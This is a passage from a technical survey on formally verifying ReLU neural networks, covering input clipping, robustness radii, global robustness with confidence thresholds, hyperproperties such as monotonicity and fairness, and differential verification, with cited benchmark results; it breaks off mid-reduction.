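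The benchmarks in *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) follow this division. Verifiers commonly split inputs for ACAS Xu, several controllers and nn4sys, a collection of networks used as components of computer systems. They split neurons for the image classifiers. Relative to other tools, nnenum, a verifier that follows the input region through the network and cuts it at unstable neurons, also did better on ACAS Xu than on the image benchmark oval22. In the verification competition results collected in the paper, it proved 139 ACAS Xu properties, as many as the best of the other tools, but only 3 on oval22, where the best tool proved 27. The image networks also differ from the ACAS Xu networks in ways other than input dimension, so dimension may explain only part of this gap.

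When a verifier splits an input, it usually recomputes the bounds of the whole network for each box. Doing the same after a neuron split would take too much computation on a large network, and according to Zhou and colleagues, existing implementations keep the bounds on the intermediate layers from the start of the search and tighten only those on the final layer. In one of their examples, with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem. Clip-and-Verify reduces this to 0.3 seconds by keeping the linear bounds on each neuron and evaluating them on a smaller input region.

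It finds the smaller region using linear bounds that verifiers already compute. Suppose the property requires f(x) ≥ 0 on a box, and the verifier has found a lower bound f(x) ≥ a·x + c. If this bound is negative somewhere in the box, the proof fails, but the property still holds wherever a·x + c ≥ 0, so the verifier only needs to check the part where a·x + c < 0. For example, if the bound on [−1, 1]² is x1 + x2 + 1, any counterexample must satisfy x1 + x2 < −1. Since neither input can be below −1, both must be negative, and the search can continue on [−1, 0]², a quarter of the original area.

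Zhou and colleagues use such constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping replaces the box with the smallest box around what remains, as in this example, and needs only one short formula per input. Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself and uses it to tighten the bounds on individual neurons. For a single constraint, this reduces to sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients, which takes about d·log d steps. Splitting a neuron also produces a linear constraint on the inputs, so both methods apply there too.

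Relaxed clipping can have no effect when there is more than one input. The constraint x1 + … + xd ≤ 0 removes half of the cube [−1, 1]^d, but for d ≥ 2 the smallest box around the other half is the whole cube, because any one input can still be 1 if another is −1. Complete clipping keeps the constraint itself, so in N_d it immediately shows that the left-hand neuron is inactive when the sum is at most 0.

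The table gives the number of subproblems on three benchmarks with input splitting, and the total time for the two forms of clipping. In lsnc, the verifier has to prove a stability condition for the controllers.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7,154,387 | 2,557,715 (150 s) | 1,533,068 (169 s) |
| lsnc | 142,293,985 | 66,412,652 (98 s) | 5,334,421 (84 s) |
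| nn4sys | 4,440,252 | 2,300,894 (1,166 s) | 2,141,288 (2,846 s) |

Complete clipping always leaves the fewest subproblems, but each one takes longer, and on nn4sys the total time more than doubles. Complete clipping helps more on harder problems. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, the verifier without clipping did not finish in three days. With relaxed clipping it finished the proof in 58 hours, and with complete clipping it took 22 hours and 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, the verifier finished only with complete clipping. These drone problems have few inputs compared with an image, but the verifier has to cover a large part of the state space.

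Clipping produced smaller gains with neuron splitting. It raised the number of proved properties from 121 to 131 on a benchmark of photographs in 100 categories, using the strongest version of the verifier. On a vision transformer with 3,072 inputs, it raised the share of proved properties from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

### Why counterexamples can become easier to find

More inputs can also help a search for counterexamples. A gradient search calculates how the output responds to a small change in each input, adjusts all the inputs to bring the output closer to a violation, and repeats. One backward pass through the network gives all d derivatives, so a step takes little more computation than running the network.

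The property N_d(x) ≤ 0.9d is false, since N_d reaches d at two corners of the cube. For every d, a gradient search finds a violation from almost any starting point, because it pushes all the inputs towards 1 if their sum is positive and towards −1 if it is negative. Random testing gets much worse as d grows. One random input in 100 violates the property for d = 2, but only about one in 10^18 (2/20!) does for d = 20. So on the same network, a gradient search easily refutes a false property at any dimension, while input splitting with interval bounds needs exponentially many boxes to prove a true one. In general, a gradient search can stop at a local optimum, so its failure to find a violation does not prove the property.

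For image classifiers, the counterexamples to robustness are adversarial examples, slightly altered images that receive a different label. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2018) explains why more pixels could make them easier to produce. A neuron with d inputs is usually initialised with weights of typical size 1/√d, which keeps the scale of its output independent of d. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the d contributions of about ε/√d add up to about ε√d. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and alter the output by only about ε. With ε = 0.01, the attacker changes the output by about 0.28 for 784 inputs and about 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

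Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that this √d growth holds for most common architectures before training. In their experiments, it persisted after ordinary training and after training on adversarial examples, but it weakened and eventually vanished as they penalised large gradients more strongly. The growth is therefore avoidable even when a network has many inputs.

### The argument from geometry and its critics

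Another explanation is based on the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose a classifier on the cube [−1, 1]^d labels inputs by the sign of x1 + … + xd. For a random input, the sum is typically about √(d/3) in size. The distance to the boundary is the size of the sum divided by √d, which is about 0.58 for any d. The diagonal of the cube has length 2√d, so for large d most points are close to the boundary relative to the size of the cube. Changing each coordinate by about 0.58/√d, which is 0.02 for d = 784, is typically enough to cross the boundary.

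This is an example of concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any set that occupies half of the volume. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, review several proofs that use it to show that adversarial examples are inevitable. In the version by Shafahi and colleagues, the images of a class come from the unit cube with a probability density of at most U, and the classifier assigns that class to less than half of the cube. A random image of the class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε, with a probability of at least

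1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε).

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.3%. A distance of 1, spread evenly over a photograph with 150,528 values, changes each value by only 0.0026.

The weak point is U. At ε = 1, the formula gives a probability above 0 only if U is less than about 145, which means that the images of the class would have to fill at least 1/145 of the cube. But almost every point of the cube is an image of random noise, and photographs of cats fill a far smaller part of it. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object on these grounds, arguing that higher resolution should make classification easier because neighbouring pixels become more alike and the distribution of images becomes more concentrated. Pal and colleagues proved that robust classifiers can exist if the classes are sufficiently concentrated and well separated.

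Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested both the assumption and the conclusion by reducing high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of inputs but kept the content the same. The share of the input space that each class occupies shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, which contradicts the assumption behind most of the proofs. Adversarial examples still became easier to construct, both on standard networks and on networks designed for robustness. The additional change needed to force one particular wrong label, instead of any wrong label, was small and also shrank as the resolution rose. They leave open whether the cause is the interaction of geometry and data or the architecture of the networks.

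Some measurements show an uneven trend. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019), robustness generally fell as the images grew, but under all but one of the attacks it was also worse for very small images. Such images may contain too little information for a classifier to separate the classes well.

A higher d helps a verifier only on false properties. A gradient search before the branch and bound can remove many of these, but every remaining property still needs a proof or a better search. On the benchmark with 100 categories of photographs, at most 168 properties could be true, and the strongest version of Clip-and-Verify proved 131, leaving 37 undecided.

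## Local and global properties

Properties also differ in how much of the input space they cover. A local property covers a small region around one chosen input. The standard example is local robustness at an input x* with radius ε, which requires every input within distance ε of x* to get the same label as x*. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate, so the region is a box with sides of length 2ε. A global property covers the whole input domain, such as every possible image of 784 pixels.

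Many papers also call a property global if it compares arbitrary pairs of inputs, for example "any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label". Coverage and comparison are independent. The property N(x) ≤ 3 on all of [−1, 1]² covers the whole domain, but a single input is enough to refute it. The property that N never falls as x1 rises, restricted to a small box around (0.5, 0.5), compares two inputs but covers little of the domain. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of global robustness. Comparing pairs adds a second run of the network, but coverage affects the difficulty even with one run.

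### What a larger region does to the bounds

A larger region widens the range of every neuron's argument, so more neurons become unstable and the relaxation of each unstable neuron becomes looser. If the argument ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the relaxation's sloping upper line lies −l·u/(u − l) above the ReLU at 0, so doubling l and u doubles this error. These errors then widen the ranges in the next layer.

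Take the running example N(x) = |x1 + x2| on a box of radius ε around (0.5, 0.5). There x1 + x2 runs from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. At ε = 0.5 the box is the square [0, 1]², on which both neurons are stable and interval arithmetic is exact, and the same holds for every smaller ε. Beyond 0.5 both neurons are unstable. The interval bound becomes (1 + 2ε) + (2ε − 1) = 4ε, while the true maximum is still 1 + 2ε. For the property N(x) ≤ 3, this has the following effect:

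| ε | Unstable neurons | True maximum | Interval bound | Result for N(x) ≤ 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Proved in one pass |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | Proved in one pass |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.6 | Proved after one split |
| 1.1 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | Counterexample (1.6, 1.6) |

An unstable neuron does not always require a split, because a loose bound can still be enough to prove the property. Here interval arithmetic needs a split only for ε between 0.75 and 1. The sloping lines need no split even in that range, as on the square [−1, 1]².

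Some global properties are easy for the same reason. N(x) ≥ 0 holds for every pair of real numbers, and interval arithmetic proves it immediately because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

### The hardest radius

The local robustness radius at an input is the largest ε up to which the network is robust there. Other properties also have a radius. For example, the radius for N(x) ≤ 3 around (0.5, 0.5) is 1. The usual way to find a radius is a binary search that calls a verifier at each candidate ε. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* shortens this search by reusing the combinations of phases that earlier calls ruled out. If a combination allows no counterexample in a large box, it allows none in a smaller box with the same centre, so the verifier can skip it there.

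Queries close to the robustness radius are typically the hardest. Far below it, the property holds with a wide margin, so a loose bound is enough to prove it. In the example, the margin is 2 − 2ε, which shrinks to 0 as ε approaches 1, so the bounds must be almost exact. Just above the radius, counterexamples exist but are rare. At ε = 1.01, only about one input in 20,000 violates N(x) ≤ 3. At ε = 2, one in eight does, so even random testing finds a violation quickly.

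Reluplex, the solver from 2017, produced these results at two inputs of an ACAS Xu network:

| Radius | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Proved, 57 s | Proved, 6 s |
| 0.025 | Proved, 609 s | Proved, 221 s |
| 0.05 | Counterexample, 24 s | Proved, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | Counterexample, 239 s | Proved, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | Counterexample, 135 s | Proved, 14,560 s |

At the first input, the slowest query was the last proof of robustness before counterexamples appeared. At the second, the network was robust at every radius tested, and increasing ε tenfold made the proof about 2,400 times slower.

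Current verifiers are much faster but still time out more often as ε grows. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, ran α,β-CROWN on about 1,000 handwritten digits per network, first with ε = 0.03 and then with ε = 0.05:

| Network | Proved | Counterexample found | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 294 → 96 | 695 → 881 | 4 → 16 |
| 4 layers | 518 → 160 | 340 → 584 | 68 → 182 |
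| 6 layers | 402 → 102 | 313 → 507 | 125 → 231 |

The same happens when the radius is the number of pixels an attacker may change. In *FocusBranch* (2026), 99.8% of instances were verified for three pixels, 98.8% for four and 86.6% for five. There are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels out of 784, and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five.

Large radii are easy again only if the verifier is good at finding counterexamples. Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, used SYMPHONY, a general-purpose solver for mixed-integer linear programs, on three digit classifiers. They varied ε from 0.001 to 0.4, with extra values near the point where proofs give way to counterexamples. Of 798 queries, 474 reached the one-hour limit, many of them near that point. But most of the queries for which they expected a counterexample also timed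 out. They think this is probably because SYMPHONY lacks the adversarial attacks that specialised verifiers use to find counterexamples. Starting from the saved search tree of another provable radius cut the average proof time by 89% to 97%, so neighbouring radii evidently lead to similar searches. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build test cases just below the radius where proofs give way to counterexamples, because verification is difficult there.

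### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier is locally robust at every input if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that, for any ε > 0, a classifier on real-valued inputs can satisfy this only if it gives every input the same label. To see why, take two inputs with different labels and move from one to the other in steps shorter than ε. The label must change between two consecutive points, and those points are a counterexample. The argument works on any connected domain. If the network's scores are continuous, as in every ReLU network, the path also crosses the decision boundary.

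Their example is a classifier with one input, trained on five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. The predicted label changes at about 0.6946. The classifier is locally robust at all five training points for any radius below 0.0054, but it is not robust for any radius at the point where the label changes. Someone who checked only the training points might wrongly conclude that the classifier is robust in general.

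Izza and Marques-Silva therefore consider robustness certification futile and call the robustness results of the yearly verification competition incorrect. That goes too far, because a proof of local robustness at 0.7 is a correct statement about inputs near 0.7, and a boundary elsewhere doesn't contradict it. Their argument does show that local proofs at sampled inputs can never be combined into a proof for the whole domain. It also shows that verifying strict global robustness is pointless, because the answer is known in advance.

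The theorem does not apply if the domain consists of separate pieces. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* that two locally robust inputs with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and need both labels. A classifier can therefore be robust at every realistic image if the classes are far enough apart and the boundary runs through the gap between them.

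### Abstaining and confidence thresholds

One fix is to let the network abstain near the decision boundary. Leino and colleagues require only that two inputs within ε of each other never get different labels, and an abstention is compatible with any label. Their networks use a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. A network gives a label only if that label's score leads by enough that no input change within ε could make another label score higher.

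For example, let a classifier label an input "high" if N(x) > 1 and "low" otherwise. Changing both inputs by at most ε changes N by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the classifier abstains when N(x) is between 0.8 and 1.2, and every label it gives is locally robust at radius 0.1.

This needs no search, and checking an input takes little more computation than running the network. Training becomes the hard part, because the Lipschitz bounds of ordinary networks are far too large. Leino and colleagues trained networks to keep the bound small, and one of them both correctly labelled and certified 63% of the handwritten digits in the test set at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. A network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so meeting the definition does not by itself make a network useful.

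The other repair leaves the network unchanged and weakens the property. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, define confidence as the highest probability in the softmax output. They require, for all inputs x and x′ within ε of each other,

conf(x) > κ implies that x and x′ have the same label.

Two labels that tie for the highest probability have at most ½ each, so any threshold κ of ½ or more exempts the boundary. The property can still fail if the confidence rises too steeply near the boundary. In the "high" and "low" example, let the two scores be N(x) and 1. A change of 0.1 in each input can change the difference between the scores by 0.2, and a difference of 0.2 corresponds to a confidence of e^0.2/(e^0.2 + 1), or about 0.55. The classifier is therefore globally robust for ε = 0.1 with κ = 0.55, but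 not with a lower threshold.

A higher threshold makes the property weaker and usually faster to prove, because the property applies to fewer inputs. In one test on ACAS Xu in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), verification timed out at a threshold of 0.6, took 6,742 seconds at 0.7 and 182 seconds at 0.99. However, the proof does not cover inputs below the threshold.

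Because the softmax contains exponentials, Athavale and colleagues enclose it in a linear relaxation. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) avoids exponentials by measuring confidence as the difference between a label's score and the next highest score. It then searches for the smallest difference δ above which the classifier is robust, which gives a measure of robustness instead of a yes-or-no answer.

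### Counterexamples that never occur

A global property covers every input in the domain, including those the network will never receive. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) checked whether digit classifiers are always confident when they choose a particular label. The verifier found counterexamples, but they were often random noise, and none that the researchers looked at resembled the digits in the dataset. Such inputs violate the property, but an engineer can't learn much from them about how the network will behave in use.

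The objection is weaker for a controller with a few physical measurements as inputs, because many combinations of their values can occur. Engineers can often exclude impossible combinations with explicit constraints. Linear constraints add no neurons and may shorten the search by removing part of the region. But nobody can write linear constraints that separate images of digits from noise.

For this purpose, Xie and colleagues use an autoencoder, a second network trained to reproduce its input. It usually does this well for inputs that resemble its training data and badly for others. Xie and colleagues therefore apply the property only to inputs x for which the autoencoder's output g(x) is within a chosen distance of x. The counterexamples found under this condition looked much more like digits.

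The verifier now has to encode both networks. They share their inputs, so the number of input coordinates doesn't change, but every unstable neuron in the autoencoder adds a phase. In the experiment, each network had only one hidden layer of 10 neurons, and Xie and colleagues reduced the images to 14 by 14 pixels to keep verification feasible. Nearly all their queries finished within the 30-minute limit, but the networks were too small for this to be much evidence about larger ones.

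The same method can express concepts that no formula captures. If one network detects stop signs, the property for another network can be "if the detector finds a stop sign, brake". The proof then depends on the detector, because the property does not require the car to brake for a sign the detector misses. Xie and colleagues recommend training the two networks on different data, and preferably with different architectures, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

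An autoencoder does not indicate how probable an input is. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024), in *VeriFlow*, use a flow model instead, an invertible network F that turns random points z from a simple distribution into realistic inputs F(z). They design it so that the most typical inputs with a total probability of q, such as 99%, are exactly the outputs F(z) for which

|z1| + … + |zd| ≤ r(q).

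This works because F stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere, so the most probable points z become the most probable inputs. The verifier then searches over z, and the network it checks is the flow followed by the classifier. The condition on z is linear, F is piecewise affine, and d stays the same. But the flow's layers come before the classifier's, so errors in relaxing the flow widen the ranges that enter the classifier. In an experiment with the digits 0 and 9, the counterexamples found without the flow were again noise, while those found with it were typical inputs.

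Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution learned from a tiny part of the input space may be wrong, and that improbable inputs can still occur. The second objection matters most for security, since an attacker can choose an improbable input.

Given a distribution over inputs, one can ask how often a property fails. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) measures the probability of a violation instead of requiring robustness everywhere. Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, include the input distribution in the specification and check whether the property holds with at least a given probability. A probabilistic requirement can tolerate violations near the boundary, but it is harder to verify, because computing an exact probability requires integrating the density over all the regions where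 the property holds.

Expert review takes place after the search, and Afzal and colleagues apply it to local robustness. Counterexamples can also be misleading there. For example, an altered 0 may look so much like a 6 that the label 6 is reasonable. Afzal and colleagues call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's label for it. Experts cannot review thousands of images, so the study used nine other classifiers instead and accepted a label if at least three of them agreed on it. For the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, this method marked 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives. A manual check corrected the number to 79, or about 11%.

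Reviewing a counterexample adds nothing to the solver's work, but rejecting it does not prove the property. The verifier has to keep searching because a genuine counterexample may still exist. Afzal and colleagues therefore also changed the query. The verifier accepted any label that the other classifiers had given to the original image and searched only for inputs with a label outside this set. The conditions remain linear, and the number of timeouts hardly changed, falling from 231 to 230 on the six-layer network at ε = 0.05. On the two-layer network at ε = 0.03, the number of proofs rose from 294 to 307, and a manual check found that only 22 of the 682 remaining counterexamples were false positives.

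## Property arity: how many runs of the network a property compares

The property arity k is the number of runs of the network that one counterexample involves. The property N(x) ≤ 3 has arity 1, because a single input with an output above 3 refutes it. Monotonicity has arity 2. A network is monotone in its first input if its output never falls when x1 rises and the other inputs stay the same. The running example N(x) = |x1 + x2| is not monotone, since its output is 1 at (−1, 0) and 0 at (0, 0). Neither output violates the property on its own, so the counterexample needs both runs.

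Local robustness also compares outputs, but it has arity 1. The input x* is fixed, so the verifier can run the network on it once before the search and treat the resulting label as a constant in the property. Global robustness has no fixed reference point, so the verifier has to find both inputs.

### Hyperproperties

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider introduced the term hyperproperty in 2008 for requirements that relate several executions of a program. The classic example from computer security is non-interference, which requires that a program's output not depend on its secret inputs. Showing a violation requires two executions that differ only in the secret inputs and produce different outputs.

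Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, define the same concept for neural networks. With two runs, a hyperproperty requires that for every pair of inputs x and x′,

P(x, x′) implies Q(x, x′, N(x), N(x′)).

Q can refer to the inputs as well as the outputs. It must do so for Lipschitz continuity, which limits the difference between the outputs to K times the distance between the inputs. The table lists the most common examples.

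| Property | Inputs compared | Requirement on the outputs | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity in input i | x′i ≥ xi, all other coordinates equal | N(x′) ≥ N(x) | 2 |
| Global robustness | Each coordinate differs by at most ε | Same label, or outputs at most δ apart | 2 |
| Non-interference | Equal in all public inputs | N(x) = N(x′) | 2 |
| Dependency fairness | Equal except for a sensitive attribute with A possible values | Same label for all A inputs | A, or 2 at a time |
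| Equivalence of N1 and N2 | The same input for both networks | N1(x) = N2(x) | 1 of each network |

The same-label version of global robustness needs an exemption near the decision boundary, because otherwise only constant classifiers satisfy it.

Boetius and Leue's formula for monotonicity requires only x′i ≥ xi and leaves the other coordinates free. This is much stronger than monotonicity, because two inputs with the same xi would have to give the same output whatever their other coordinates were, so the output could depend only on xi. The table's definition, which Wurm also uses, keeps the other coordinates equal.

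Dependency fairness requires that changing a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, never changes the label. Boetius and Leue compare all A versions of a person at once, one for each value of the attribute. But two runs are enough for a counterexample, because if the labels are not all the same, some version's label differs from the first version's (leaving aside ties between labels). A verifier can therefore answer A − 1 questions with two runs each instead of one question with A runs. Boetius and Leue use dependency fairness as an example but consider it too simple for practice, since any network that does not receive the attribute satisfies it, even if other inputs reveal the attribute indirectly.

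Equivalence matters when engineers compress or retrain a network and want the new version to behave like the old one. Exact equality is usually too strict once the weights have been rounded, so they may instead require that the outputs differ by at most δ or that the labels agree.

### Self-composition

The standard way to verify a hyperproperty is self-composition, which treats k copies of the network as a single large network that takes all k inputs. A counterexample to the hyperproperty is then an ordinary counterexample for the large network, so an existing verifier can search for it.

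The composed network has k·d inputs and k times as many neurons as the original. If the original has R linear regions, each run's input can lie in any of them, which gives up to R^k combinations. N has two regions, so two runs have four combinations. A network with five inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons can have 2,369,936 regions, and so up to about 5.6·10^12 pairs of regions. This is also why it helps to split a fairness question into smaller queries. With R = 1,000 and an attribute with five values, one joint query has up to 10^15 combinations, while four queries with two runs each have up to 4 million in total.

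The conditions that link the runs often remove many of the extra inputs. In a monotonicity query, the two runs share all input coordinates but one, so together they have d + 1 free inputs, or three for N. A fairness query has d − 1 free inputs however many runs it compares, because each copy receives a fixed value of the attribute. An equivalence query has d free inputs. In these cases, a higher arity adds neurons but hardly changes the input dimension.

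Global robustness has 2d free inputs, but its two runs start from nearby points, which mostly fall in the same region. If the two points differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, the runs of N can have different phases only where |x1 + x2| ≤ 0.2, which is 19% of the square [−1, 1]².

Some verifiers don't accept constraints that link inputs. Boetius and Leue assume only that the verifier can handle a box of inputs and a threshold on one output, and they build the links into the network. A small network in front of the copies generates the inputs to be compared, and another behind them computes a number that is non-negative if and only if Q holds. The weights of these two networks are derived directly from the property, not trained, so the networks represent it exactly.

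For global robustness, the network in front takes an input x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −ε and ε. It outputs x and x + τ, with x + τ clipped to the permitted range. Clipping a coordinate takes one maximum and one minimum, and each needs one ReLU, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b. A 784-pixel image therefore needs 1,568 extra ReLUs, all of which are unstable when the search begins because x covers the whole range. A verifier that accepts linear constraints between the inputs does not need these neurons.

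Boetius and Leue left experiments with this construction for future work. They noted that verifying global robustness was infeasible with the tools of 2017, but that specialised methods have since succeeded, and they expected such methods to remain necessary. A small example shows why copying the network is often not enough.

### What separate bounds lose

Suppose a verifier has to prove that N's outputs differ by at most 0.3 for any two inputs in [−1, 1]² that differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate. The property holds because x1 + x2 changes by at most 0.2, so its absolute value does too. But interval arithmetic, applied to each copy of N separately, gives the range [0, 4] for both outputs. From these ranges, the verifier can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 4, which is 20 times the true maximum of 0.2.

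Tighter bounds on each copy do not solve the problem. Even the exact range of N, [0, 2], allows N(x) and N(x′) to differ by 2, because two separate ranges do not express that N(x′) can be near 2 only if N(x) is too.

A linear relaxation of both copies, with the constraints on the distance between x and x′ included, also gives 2. At the input (0, 0), the relaxation allows each neuron any output from 0 to 1, independently in each copy. It therefore allows N(x) = 0 and N(x′) = 2 even when x and x′ are the same input.

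The verifier can recover the connection between the two runs by splitting. Once it has fixed the sign of x1 + x2 in both runs, each copy is affine, and a linear program gives the exact bound of 0.2 in each of the four cases. In a larger network, the verifier may have to split on many neurons in both copies before the bounds reflect that the runs are close, which can take far more work than the additional variables alone would. For N, a tighter relaxation proves the property without splitting, using the same four inputs and four neurons.

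### Tracking the difference between runs

Differential verification computes bounds on the difference between the runs directly. Let z and z′ be the arguments of the same neuron in two runs, and let δ = z′ − z. An affine layer multiplies the differences by its weights, and its constant terms cancel. A ReLU never reverses or enlarges a difference, so

min(δ, 0) ≤ ReLU(z′) − ReLU(z) ≤ max(δ, 0),

whatever the value of z.

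For the left-hand neuron of N, the difference δ lies between −0.2 and 0.2. For the right-hand neuron, the difference is −δ, which has the same range. Using intervals, the verifier can bound the change in each neuron's output by 0.2 and the change in N's output by 0.4. This last bound is ten times tighter than the separate bounds but still too loose to prove a limit of 0.3.

Bounding each neuron with a sloping line closes the gap. Between −0.2 and 0.2, max(δ, 0) is never above the line δ/2 + 0.1. The corresponding line for the right-hand neuron is −δ/2 + 0.1. Adding the two lines cancels δ and leaves 0.2, the exact bound. The same cancellation gave the exact maximum of N in a single run.

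Difference tracking can also prove monotonicity in one pass. Consider the network

H(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2).

If x1 rises by t and x2 stays the same, both arguments rise by t, so neither neuron's output falls and H is monotone in x1. Separate interval bounds on [−1, 1]² give H a range of [0, 4] in each run, so they show only that its output falls by at most 4.

Brandon Paulsen, Jingbo Wang and Chao Wang introduced this kind of analysis in ReluDiff (2020), for pairs of networks with the same structure and slightly different weights. Suppose a modified version of N computes |1.01·x1 + x2|. The arguments of corresponding neurons differ by 0.01·x1 or its negative, so difference tracking with sloping lines shows that the outputs differ by at most 0.01. Bounding each network separately with intervals gives a limit of 4.02. Later methods apply the idea to two runs of one network. The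 2026 work on differential zonotopes does this for global robustness. Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding (2022) links the hidden neurons of the two copies as well as their inputs.

The benefit of difference tracking depends on the runs being close. If x and x′ can be anywhere in the square, δ ranges from −4 to 4, and the interval version of difference tracking bounds the difference between the outputs of N by 8. Bounding each run separately gives a tighter bound of 4, so a verifier should keep both kinds of bounds. Difference tracking also needs a correspondence between neurons, which two networks with different architectures do not have.

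### Two-run queries in practice

Athavale and colleagues tested self-composition on their version of global robustness and fairness, which applies only to inputs classified with a confidence above a threshold κ. They trained one small network, with at most 50 neurons, on each of four datasets about credit applicants, incomes, criminal defendants (COMPAS) and law students. They then gave two copies of each network to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. Marabou has no constraint for "these two labels differ", so they ran a separate query for each label.

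The robustness queries took at most about a minute each. For the credit network, Marabou found counterexamples at confidence thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for inputs that were far apart. It proved the other three networks robust for every confidence above 0.5, in 50 seconds or less.

The fairness queries took more varied amounts of time:

| Network | Sensitive attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
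|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Gender | 0.5 | Proved | 10 s |
| Credit | Age | 0.5 | Proved | 11 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | Counterexample | 7 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | Counterexample | 18 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | Counterexample | 26 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | Proved | 171 min 15 s |

The last query took about 400 times as long as the one before it, though both had the same network and arity. The last query lies just past the threshold at which counterexamples disappear, where queries are typically hardest.

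The scope of that last proof is also unclear. Marabou cannot represent the softmax exactly, so Athavale and colleagues replaced the sigmoid in it with 35 straight segments that deviate by up to 0.005. Their soundness theorem extends a proof for the approximated network to the real one only with a margin of at least 0.01 in the confidence, which is ten times the distance between 0.999 and 1. The experiments show that two-run proofs are feasible for networks of this size, but they included no matching one-run queries that would show how much harder the second run makes verification.

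*Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) reports times for both kinds of query, but on decision trees rather than neural networks. Lateral spreading is the sideways movement of ground during an earthquake. The models predict it from four measurements: groundwater depth, slope, distance to the nearest free face (such as a riverbank) and the strength of the shaking. Kumar trained them on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The main model adds up the outputs of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves in total. Each tree divides the input space into finitely many boxes and has a constant output on each, so the solver Z3 can decide a linear property exactly.

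Three of the four requirements involve only one run of the model. For example, the model should never predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres deep. The fourth, monotonicity, compares two runs, because it requires that stronger shaking never lower the predicted risk. One-run queries typically took less than 5 seconds, while the direct monotonicity query, which used two copies of the model, took 480 seconds.

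This ratio of about 100 exaggerates the effect of arity. The 480-second query ended in a proof, on a version of the model that Kumar had trained to be monotone. The one-run queries on the same version all ended in counterexamples, which are often faster to find. On the version without this constraint, Z3 found a counterexample to monotonicity within a second, even though the query compared two runs. A one-run query took 1,331 seconds on another type of model, which adds up functions of one or two measurements.

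Kumar then replaced the direct query with 100 smaller ones, one per tree. A sum of non-decreasing functions is non-decreasing, so it is enough to prove that each tree is non-decreasing. The 100 checks took 0.6 seconds in total. Each check still compares two inputs, so the arity is the same, but the solver no longer has to consider combinations of leaves from different trees. The trees average 24 leaves each, so it has only about 60,000 pairs of leaves to compare across all the checks.

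The shortcut can fail for a model that is monotone as a whole. For example, x − x/2 rises with x, but its term −x/2 falls. The shortcut worked here because training had forced every tree to be monotone, which reduced the model's accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%. The same argument applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the output is a weighted sum of neurons. It proves that H is monotone, but it can't show whether N is, because N's right-hand neuron falls as x1 rises. In deeper networks the layers are composed instead of added, so a verifier has to track the differences from layer to layer.

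### Why the complexity class stays the same

For ReLU networks, Wurm proves that verifying monotonicity is coNP-complete, the same complexity as verifying linear properties of a single run. The same holds for non-interference, equivalence of two networks, and counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires the label to stay the same when a fixed affine map switches a protected attribute.

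The short certificate for a violation is again a guess of the neurons' phases, but it covers both copies of the network, so it is only twice as long.

Hardness again comes from 3-SAT. Let C(z) be the network from the earlier reduction that counts satisfied clauses, and let m be the number of clauses. Then

g(z) = ReLU(C(z) − (m − 1))

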